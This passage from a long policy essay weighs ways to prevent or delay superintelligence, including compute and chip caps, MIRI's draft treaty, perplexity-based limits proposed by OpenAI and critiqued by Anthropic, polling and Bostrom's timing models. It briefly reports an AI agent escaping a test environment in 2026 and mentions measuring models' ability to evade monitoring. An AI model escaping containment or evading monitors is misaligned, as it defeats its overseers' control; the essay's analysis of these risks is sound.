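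The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, so the factor of 350 comes from extrapolating far beyond the models tested. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning, which have since become central. The study gives good reason to doubt that methods would keep improving threefold a year under a strict cap, but it doesn't establish how much slower progress would be.

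### What happens if compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure called the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, while compute also grew at a steady rate.

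In their model, capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of methods, A. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which take an amount of compute E:

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The time horizon therefore grows in proportion to compute. If compute grows half as fast, the doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The results roughly followed the straight line on a logarithmic scale that the theoretical model predicts, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. They do not consider two families decisive.

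They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In this forecast, AI can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute keeps growing at its old rate. An 80% success rate is delayed by seven years. AI has advanced quickly since they made the forecast, so the length of the delays is more informative than the dates. This slowdown would come from ordinary business plans, and a legal limit could restrict compute much more.

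The same equation gives a rough idea of what a complete freeze would do. If methods are improving threefold a year when E stops growing, they would take about 33 years to become 10,000 times better with a β of 0.25, 180 years with a β of 0.5, and 9,100 years with a β of 1. Progress in this model slows but never stops, so even here a freeze does not make superintelligence impossible.

A cap on the size of individual training runs would not produce such a freeze. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research compute for the final training of its models and 90% for experiments. Most of those experiments are much smaller than the final run. Companies that could no longer do very large runs would have more chips available for small ones. A government that wants to slow algorithmic progress would therefore also have to limit the total number of chips.

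### When AI does most of the research

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, not researchers, limit progress, so their model rules out a software-only singularity, which would need no extra chips. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, a cap could fail much sooner. If methods improved tenfold each year, the gap in the example would close in four years.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate when progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people. They multiply three numbers:

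1. how much methods improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1;
2. how much one more point on an index of AI capability raises research productivity;
3. how much better methods raise that index, which they put at about 6.5.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, which requires the second number to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A rough estimate, based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, is about 9%. That makes the product roughly 0.6, although the gains per point have been rising. Ho and Whitfill's higher estimates, which Chan and colleagues used, apply to a workforce that is already fully automated, so the two results are compatible.

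People disagree about how long a cap would last largely because nobody has settled whether AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and another economist tried to measure how well labour replaces compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

AI systems that do research also need chips, so governments could try to limit how many of these systems run. A cap on training would not do this, because developers could still run the models they have already trained. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

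Aguirre's limit on operation treats connected models as a single system, so it would cover a team of AI models doing research, but his starting figure of 10^20 FLOP a second is far too high to keep such a team small. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one fragment of text, or 10^13 FLOP a second to write fifty fragments a second. The limit would therefore allow ten million copies to work together. To restrict a team to a thousand copies, governments would have to lower the limit to 10^16 FLOP a second, which is about what ten H100 chips can do. Inspectors could hardly find every group of ten chips, so governments would also have to control who has access to the models that can do the research.

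## Bans, treaties and the political will to prevent superintelligence

Governments will limit chips, research or access to AI models only if they want to. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne use "cultural plateau" to mean a future in which humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. In Chalmers' terms, this is a motivational defeater. The three philosophers list it as one of four ways in which people might survive such AI. The others are that scientific barriers stop anyone from building it, that its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity, and that people can reliably detect and disable any system that tries.

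In *Defending Alignment*, a commentary on a paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Svarc points out that the three philosophers are asking about the next few thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting 3,000 years, a ban could have no more than about a one-in-4,300 chance of failing in any given year. The philosophers raise challenges for all four stories. A ban faces a collective action problem, since a company or country that pursued superintelligence alone might gain a great deal even if everyone would prefer that nobody did. People also disagree about whether the danger is real. Svarc disputes what the philosophers say about an AI's goals, but this doesn't resolve the difficulties with a ban.

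### A prohibition with two conditions

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until most scientists agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon.

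The first condition requires scientists to agree that people will build superintelligence safely, not just that a careful developer could. If they never agree, the prohibition is permanent. The Statement also doesn't guarantee that development may proceed once both conditions are met.

It leaves most practical matters open, such as who would judge whether there was a consensus, whether the public in every country has to agree, and what would happen to a developer who ignored the ban. That made it easier for people with little else in common to sign, but a government could not enact the ban as written.

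### The draft treaty

A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, described how such a prohibition could work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their agreement has six main parts:

1. The United States and China form an executive council, which can add members, and try to bring in every other country.
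2. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.
3. Intelligence agencies and police locate the AI chips that already exist, and officials track new ones from the factory.
4. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, has to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
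5. Governments forbid research that leads towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. Narrow uses such as self-driving cars remain legal.
6. Members answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and can escalate to other ways of disrupting the work.

The agreement's upper threshold is low enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's first reasoning model, from January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could go on using the existing model.

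The research ban is the most unusual part, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea". They want one anyway because better training methods would weaken the sixteen-chip rule. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, then after four years the same chips could match the five-year model in about three weeks. Eventually inspectors would have to look for home computers. A sudden invention would be worse, because it might give governments no warning that their thresholds were out of date.

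Scher and colleagues want the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. Their possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They aim to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, so the agreement might end with somebody building one.

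They believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that it could become insufficient if delayed, because rules on training are not enough once AI can do much of the research itself. AI already does a good part of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would probably also need to limit how developers use their existing models.

### What inspectors could find

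Large AI data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors with access to one can also check what its chips are doing, though this is harder than counting them. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors start by determining whether the chips are running an existing model or training a new one. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because a model in training spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

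Without physical access, inspectors would learn much less. Controls built into the chips might one day replace some visits, but owners could refuse to install the necessary software, and nobody could force them to without knowing where the chips were. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on locating existing chips. If a rule covered only new chips, each government would suspect the other of hiding old ones.

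Research leaves fewer traces than data centres do. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers, and check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. If a secret project employed 1,000 people, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in a given year, there would be a 63% chance that somebody exposed it that year. The individual chances would be much lower in a police state. The Soviet Union, for example, hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for well over a decade.

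Inspectors may struggle to interpret what they find, even with full access. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside evaluators with unusually good access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what it showed as a whole. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might have helped rival developers.

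States would face the same conflict with more at stake, since American and Chinese inspectors could learn methods worth copying from each other's laboratories. Companies are at least getting used to outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would track how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

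### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

In a 2023 post on governance, OpenAI wrote that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence", and suggested that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime. It also raised the idea of an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI may improve each year. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman returned to the idea of limits, but proposed limiting AI's ability instead of how fast it improves.

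Their proposal has two principles. Developers should agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with limits that can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer that wants to pass a limit should first have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

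That is a little unfair, because OpenAI did suggest a measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which is

perplexity = e^loss.

The loss is the quantity in the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. A loss of 1.86 gives a perplexity of about 6.4, meaning the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among 6.4 equally likely ones. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss to 1.77 and the perplexity to 5.9.

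One clear advantage of limiting perplexity rather than compute is that governments would not have to keep lowering the limit as better methods let developers reach the same perplexity with less compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred perplexity to compute for much the same reason.

Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed it and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but saw three problems with using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss measures only pretraining and misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report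 on the reply, gives the scores Kaplan cited from Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss compared with GPT-4o | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 127 |
| o1 | About the same | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Jared Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat the measure. Some changes to training make a model's loss worse without making the model less able, so a developer could use them to stay within the limit. He also fears that developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed ones seem to have contributed to recent incidents. Lorica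 adds that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had already suggested using it with other measurements. According to 凤凰网, Jared Kaplan would add the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last matters most for prevention because it bears directly on whether AI could soon design its own successors, but METR found it hard to assess.

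### Which proposals would prevent superintelligence

| Proposal | What it limits | When people may go further | Who enforces it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Any development of superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public support | Unspecified | Prevents superintelligence until then, perhaps for good |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training compute, chips and research | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | The United States, China and other members | Prevents it, perhaps for decades |
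| Altman and Brockman's limits | How far AI surpasses people | When safeguards are good enough | Unspecified | Paces it |
| Jared Kaplan's additions | The same, with more measurements | The same | Unspecified | Paces it |

OpenAI's limits could prevent superintelligence if the first limit were set below it and no developer ever showed that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control. But their limits concern how smart superintelligence becomes, which assumes that somebody builds it. The competing companies would also need to agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard, and they would all have an interest in a lenient standard.

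### Support for slowing down within the companies

Until 2026, frontier developers mostly treated slowing down as impossible because of their rivals, but they now ask for help slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first of them to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. OpenAI followed within days. According to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

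In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, asked the American government to help build tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Amodei also signed. The signatories want the ability to slow down because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, but The Decoder notes that they do not call for a stop or a pause. By September, Pachocki was writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

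In September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Constantin quotes the company's claim that this came "at a real competitive cost". Critics can fairly say that a company which asks for rules while continuing to race gets credit for caution without giving up much. But a ban would also need the tools the employees want, such as shared measurements and outside inspectors.

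### What the public wants

Polls show that the public supports prevention more than the AI companies do. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever do so. Only 5% favoured the status quo, a figure Mowshowitz also gives in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

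Two earlier YouGov polls had similar results. In a September 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63% of 1,118 Americans said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence. In a January 2025 poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of 2,344 British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

Organisations that want stricter rules paid for all three polls. The American question of 2025 combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban, and few people would say they want a dangerous machine before anyone has shown it to be safe. A question that mentioned slower medical research or a Chinese lead might get a different answer. None of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over the issue, which is what politicians care about most. Still, politicians who backed a conditional ban would probably not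 be defying their voters.

### What governments have done

None of the governments that matter most has banned developing superintelligence. In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced models to government testing before release. That month, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety plans. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less, and many with far less. So within about a year, thresholds meant to cover the most capable models were missing some of them. Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped those models either.

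Axios reported in July 2026 that the American government had intervened twice in five weeks to restrict or delay access to particular frontier models. This shows that the government can overrule a developer quickly when it is alarmed, but restricting access to a finished model does not prevent anyone from training the next one.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Developers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, and under the Act the European Commission can fine them from August 2026. The Act regulates how companies build powerful models but does not limit how capable those models can be. The British government promised binding rules for the few companies with the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by December 2025, when more than 100 parliamentarians urged it to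 act.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, along with a plan for global governance that covers safety and wider access to AI. The organization might provide a place to negotiate limits, but the proposal does not include a ban on superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the risk, arguing that no government would accept a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. This may be too hopeful, because a leader can understand the warnings and still believe that his own country would keep control, as in the versions of the race where only one side sees the danger. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures, which require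 less agreement about how dangerous superintelligence is.

### Whether governments can ban something that does not exist

Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer who doubts that intelligence is measurable, argued in Persuasion against a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence. Unlike Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, he thinks the worry is misguided. He says that no test separates a superintelligent system from today's AI, and that nobody can tell which research leads to one. He concludes that the only effective ban would cover all related research and take every frontier model off the market. He adds that a big data centre wouldn't prove a violation, because it might be mining bitcoin or streaming films.

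Governments can ban something before it exists, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did with nuclear weapons in orbit. Superintelligence is harder to define than a nuclear weapon, but a law can avoid the definition by limiting something measurable that a developer would need, much as a speed limit avoids defining dangerous driving. MIRI's draft agreement limits training compute and the number of chips, and it lets people keep the models they already have. It also relies on inspectors inside data centers, who can distinguish AI training from other computing much better than satellites can.

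The research ban is more vulnerable to Jerry Kaplan's objection, since somebody has to decide which work is forbidden. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to draw such a line for a limit on the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. They accept that no definition will be exact and prefer to err on the side of caution by counting doubtful work towards the limit. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would stop companies from using their remaining compute for safety research. It would also restrict outsiders' use of the models, which spreads power and information.

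Westover and Sheffield also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow development for a few years. Under a ban that lasted decades, a small experiment that led to a much better method could make the other restrictions ineffective, so the law would have to cover much harmless research.

### If a country breaks the agreement

A ban in one country would not prevent superintelligence for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the closest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop other countries, one of those would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Whoever caught up would still need more time to reach superintelligence, and nobody knows how much.

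Their answer is to make cheating both detectable and unrewarding. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state gains 1 by racing while its rival holds back. If inspectors catch violators with probability d, a penalty deters only if

penalty × d > 1.

If a state would gain 1 from cheating, the penalty needed to deter it has to exceed 2 when the chance of detection is one in two, and 5 when it is one in five. But if the state thinks superintelligence would bring it world domination, its gain might be 100, and no trade sanction is severe enough to outweigh that. Deterrence would then depend on stopping the project before it succeeded, so that the violator gained nothing.

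There might be little time for that. Suppose a country expels the inspectors from a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. At the same speed per chip as before, the country could exceed the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and reach 10^26 in a month. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem. If members dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of existing AI, so they chose to keep the chips and rely on inspection and a firm response.

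A firm response could lead to war. The draft's main text mentions "other means" to disrupt a project after diplomacy and sanctions fail, which could include sabotage or air strikes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a wider war, but neither country had nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or the United States, the two countries that matter most, would be far more dangerous, and a threat to carry one out might not be credible.

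Supporters of a treaty can reply that a race also risks war, as Katzke and Futerman warn. A treaty would at least let each side see what the other was building and know in advance which actions would bring a response. This reply is convincing if the alternative is a race for military dominance. If the alternative is slower commercial competition, a treaty that commits its members to use force could create a danger of war where there was little before. A treaty between nuclear powers could leave out force and let each side resume development if the other cheated, but that threat would restrain only a government that feared a race more than it hoped to win one.

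## Delay or permanent prohibition, and what each would cost

People who sign the same treaty can want different things from it. Some want a pause that ends when developers meet stated conditions. Others want a prohibition with no end date that a later generation could lift. A few want a permanent prohibition on building superintelligence.

### What each aim requires

Somebody has to judge whether developers have met the conditions for ending a pause, such as the scientific consensus and public support listed in the Statement on Superintelligence. The pause can end too soon if developers press the judges to relax the conditions, or it can fail to end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests two ways a short pause could drag on. Leaders may intend to end it but always prefer to wait a little longer, like a swimmer at the edge of cold water. Or each generation of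 leaders may be at an age when waiting a few more decades is attractive, and so put off the decision in turn. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not if a single international body controls the timing.

An open-ended prohibition doesn't need anyone to judge when it should end, at least at first. But it has to survive changes of government even though it offers no reward at the end, and governments have to keep tightening its limits as AI methods improve.

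Permanent prevention is much harder than delay because a single failure at any time would defeat it. For a 90% chance that superintelligence never comes, the hazard rate summed over the whole future can be no more than about 0.105. If a treaty began with a 1% annual chance of failure, that chance would have to halve about every seven years to stay within that limit.

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that people will obtain every important capability unless technological development effectively ceases. Taken literally, it means that the only way to prevent superintelligence permanently is to end technological development altogether. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers this hardly realistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. If the conjecture only describes what happens when nobody interferes, people could steer research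 away from superintelligence while letting other research continue. But they would have to keep steering forever, because progress in chips, mathematics and brain science would keep making superintelligence easier to build.

### Why delay may be worth having anyway

Someone who is certain that superintelligence will come eventually can still want to delay it. Bostrom argues that even if people were bound to develop every technology they could, the order would matter, because it is better to have a protection before the danger it protects against. He calls the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones "differential technological development". For superintelligence, the most important protection would be a reliable way to align it.

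Delay would also give governments time to build better institutions, though they might not use that time. Bostrom notes that international negotiations can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Despite fearing nuclear annihilation throughout the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union achieved only limited disarmament.

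If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, each year of delay gives about eight billion people another year of life. But if it is going to cure ageing, most of the people who die during a year of delay would otherwise have been saved. The value of waiting therefore depends heavily on how likely each outcome is and how fast waiting improves the odds.

### The benefits forgone

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people an advanced civilisation could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10^13 stars and room for 10^10 people around each, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in settling it means more than 10^13 fewer lives.

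Bostrom took this as a reason for caution rather than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so any realistic delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future's potential value, while extinction would lose all of it. Ten million years is 1% of a billion years, so by this reckoning, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. But if only superintelligence could lead to such a future, prohibiting it permanently would lose nearly as much as extinction.

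The 2026 paper starts by assuming instead that only the interests of people alive today count morally, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

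His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. If it works, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect another 1,400 years or so. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

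The next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. It has a death rate m₀ before the launch, a lower death rate m₁ after a successful one, and a rate r at which the risk shrinks. Rearranged, Bostrom's solution is to launch as soon as

risk ≤ (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

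| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also short if research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

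The waits are short largely because Bostrom simplifies 40 years of remaining life to a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, since most people now alive will die decades from now. Using 0.76% in the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to 6% and, for a starting risk of 20%, lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

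Bostrom also varies the assumptions. If people value next year 3% less than this year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait falls to zero. In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once developers have an AGI they can study. If AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20% and people can choose the pace, the model's best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to get to AGI immediately, study it for about sixteen months and then launch, with a risk of roughly 10%.

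This plan relies on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed, and on developers stopping just when they are closest to the prize. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is now only a few months, much less than sixteen.

The paper also models a conditional pause, in which developers test the AGI repeatedly and it fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. In the scenario with AGI five years away and slow safety progress, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by two years. A rule that responds to evidence does better than a fixed date, provided that whoever is in charge acts on a bad result.

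Commenters on the forum LessWrong mostly attacked the paper's moral assumption. One pointed out that besides long, pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his final position, and that he was working out what one part of a more complex morality would imply. He also says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

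Delaying superintelligence would lead to far fewer deaths if medicine could slow ageing without it. Bostrom accepts that less advanced AI might achieve this. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now. A prohibition that left narrow medical tools alone, as MIRI's draft agreement is meant to, could therefore lead to far fewer deaths than one that stopped all AI research.

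### Surveillance and concentrated power

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is about technologies so destructive that civilisation could not survive them without far stronger policing or world government. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. To prevent disaster, a state might have to watch everybody all the time. In his example, each citizen wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can listen in. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output.

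Bostrom lists several dangers of such a system. It could protect a despot from rebellion and leave people with unpopular opinions nowhere to hide. A world government strong enough to impose its will on every country would be a single point of failure, because whoever captured it might never allow an alternative. Bostrom told Cherwell, Oxford University's student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" but argues only that general protection against such technologies would require it.

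A prohibition on superintelligence would not need freedom tags today, because inspectors can watch large data centres without watching everyone. If better methods eventually let people build a superintelligence on home computers, a government would have to choose between intrusive surveillance and abandoning the prohibition. The loss of liberty therefore grows the longer the prohibition lasts, and grows faster if research on methods continues. This is a serious objection to permanent prevention but a much weaker one to a ten-year pause.

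Allowing superintelligence might also lead to surveillance. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger is the power a superintelligence would give people, even if it never escaped their control. It might find cheap ways to make terrible weapons, and somebody would remove the safeguards that stop it from sharing those methods. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open-weight language model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. If a superintelligence put such weapons within everyone's reach, governments would have the same reason to watch everybody.

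### Chips and methods that pile up

A pause can also make later progress more sudden. Suppose governments stop large training runs for five years, but each year computing power still grows 2.5-fold and methods improve 1.5-fold. The first run after the pause could then have about 740 times the effective compute of the last run before it (3.75^5). Society would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between, and safety researchers could not have studied them.

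The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If the stock of chips stopped growing too, the factor would be about 7.6, and smaller still if methods improve more slowly without growing compute, as the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not train larger models. But governments can reduce the jump only by limiting chips and research, which would also hold back harmless uses of AI during the pause.

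Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects, and a pause that came too early could make people unwilling to try again. These are mostly arguments about how and when to pause. A treaty that also bound the armed forces would avoid the first problem, if inspectors could enforce it.

### Whether there is a good version to wait for

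Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a global ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their proposed treaty has no time limit, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence after a very long delay, and have suggested that genetically engineered geniuses could help make it safe. Soares sees a ban as a way to avoid misaligned superintelligence and get an aligned one, which Borretti quotes him as calling "our best bet" for turning the resources of the universe into flourishing, fun and art.

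Borretti thinks there may be no good version of superintelligence. In Borretti's scenario, AI does every job better than people, and the government supports everyone by taxing the AI economy. The government's revenue no longer depends on people's work, so it has no economic reason to educate them or even keep them alive. People cannot strike, and they cannot rebel because a superintelligent system watches each of them. Others propose laws and institutions to protect people, but Borretti replies that people would still be superfluous.

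This argument assumes that people keep their power only while others need their labour. This is partly true, since governments that live on oil revenue often care less about what their citizens want. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and retired people have plenty of political influence in countries where they do little paid work. Soares could also answer that a truly aligned superintelligence would not help a government to get rid of its people. That depends on whom it is aligned with. A system that obeyed the government would make Borretti's scenario more likely, and Nielsen has a similar worry about power. So Borretti shows that aligning a superintelligence only in the narrow sense of making it obedient would not be enough, but does not show that every superintelligence would end in ruin.

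Soares and Borretti could support the same treaty for decades. They would disagree if researchers announced that they had solved alignment, because Soares would then have a reason to lift the ban and Borretti would not. Borretti concedes that "we can't control what the world looks like a million years from now," but writes that people have some control over what companies are building today. In practice, this argument supports an open-ended prohibition.

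If nobody knows who is right, such a prohibition has the advantage that a later generation can lift it if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas they may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. This advantage means less to people who are now too old or ill to outlive even a thirty-year ban.

### Institutions to guide research

Nielsen thinks people should ask which future they want and build institutions that guide which technologies they explore and in what order, rather than choose between acceleration and a standstill. Nielsen doubts that anyone can simply keep the good discoveries and skip the bad ones, because a deep understanding of nature makes both possible. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also to nuclear weapons.

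The alternative is to make the world better able to cope with new dangers. Societies protect themselves from fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire brigades, not by designing matches that arsonists can't use. The United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014. Nielsen wants a similar effort against engineered viruses and other new threats.

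The comparison with fire also shows why speed matters, because cities learned to write fire codes by surviving many fires. Nielsen has considerable faith in people's ability to solve problems as they arise if there is no superintelligence. But a superintelligence might discover threats ten or a hundred times faster, while society-wide defences would still develop only as fast as institutions can act. This is a good argument for delay, though it doesn't establish when institutions would be ready.

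### Disagreements about facts and about values

A single example can separate some of these disagreements. Suppose everyone agrees that launching superintelligence today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) adds the chance that something else destroys civilisation during the wait. If superintelligence would end those other dangers, people who want only to maximise humanity's chance of survival should launch when another year of waiting would add more danger than it removed.

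| Whose lives count | Further assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | They die at 2.5% a year, as in Bostrom's model | None |
| People alive today | They die at 0.76% a year | About 5 years |
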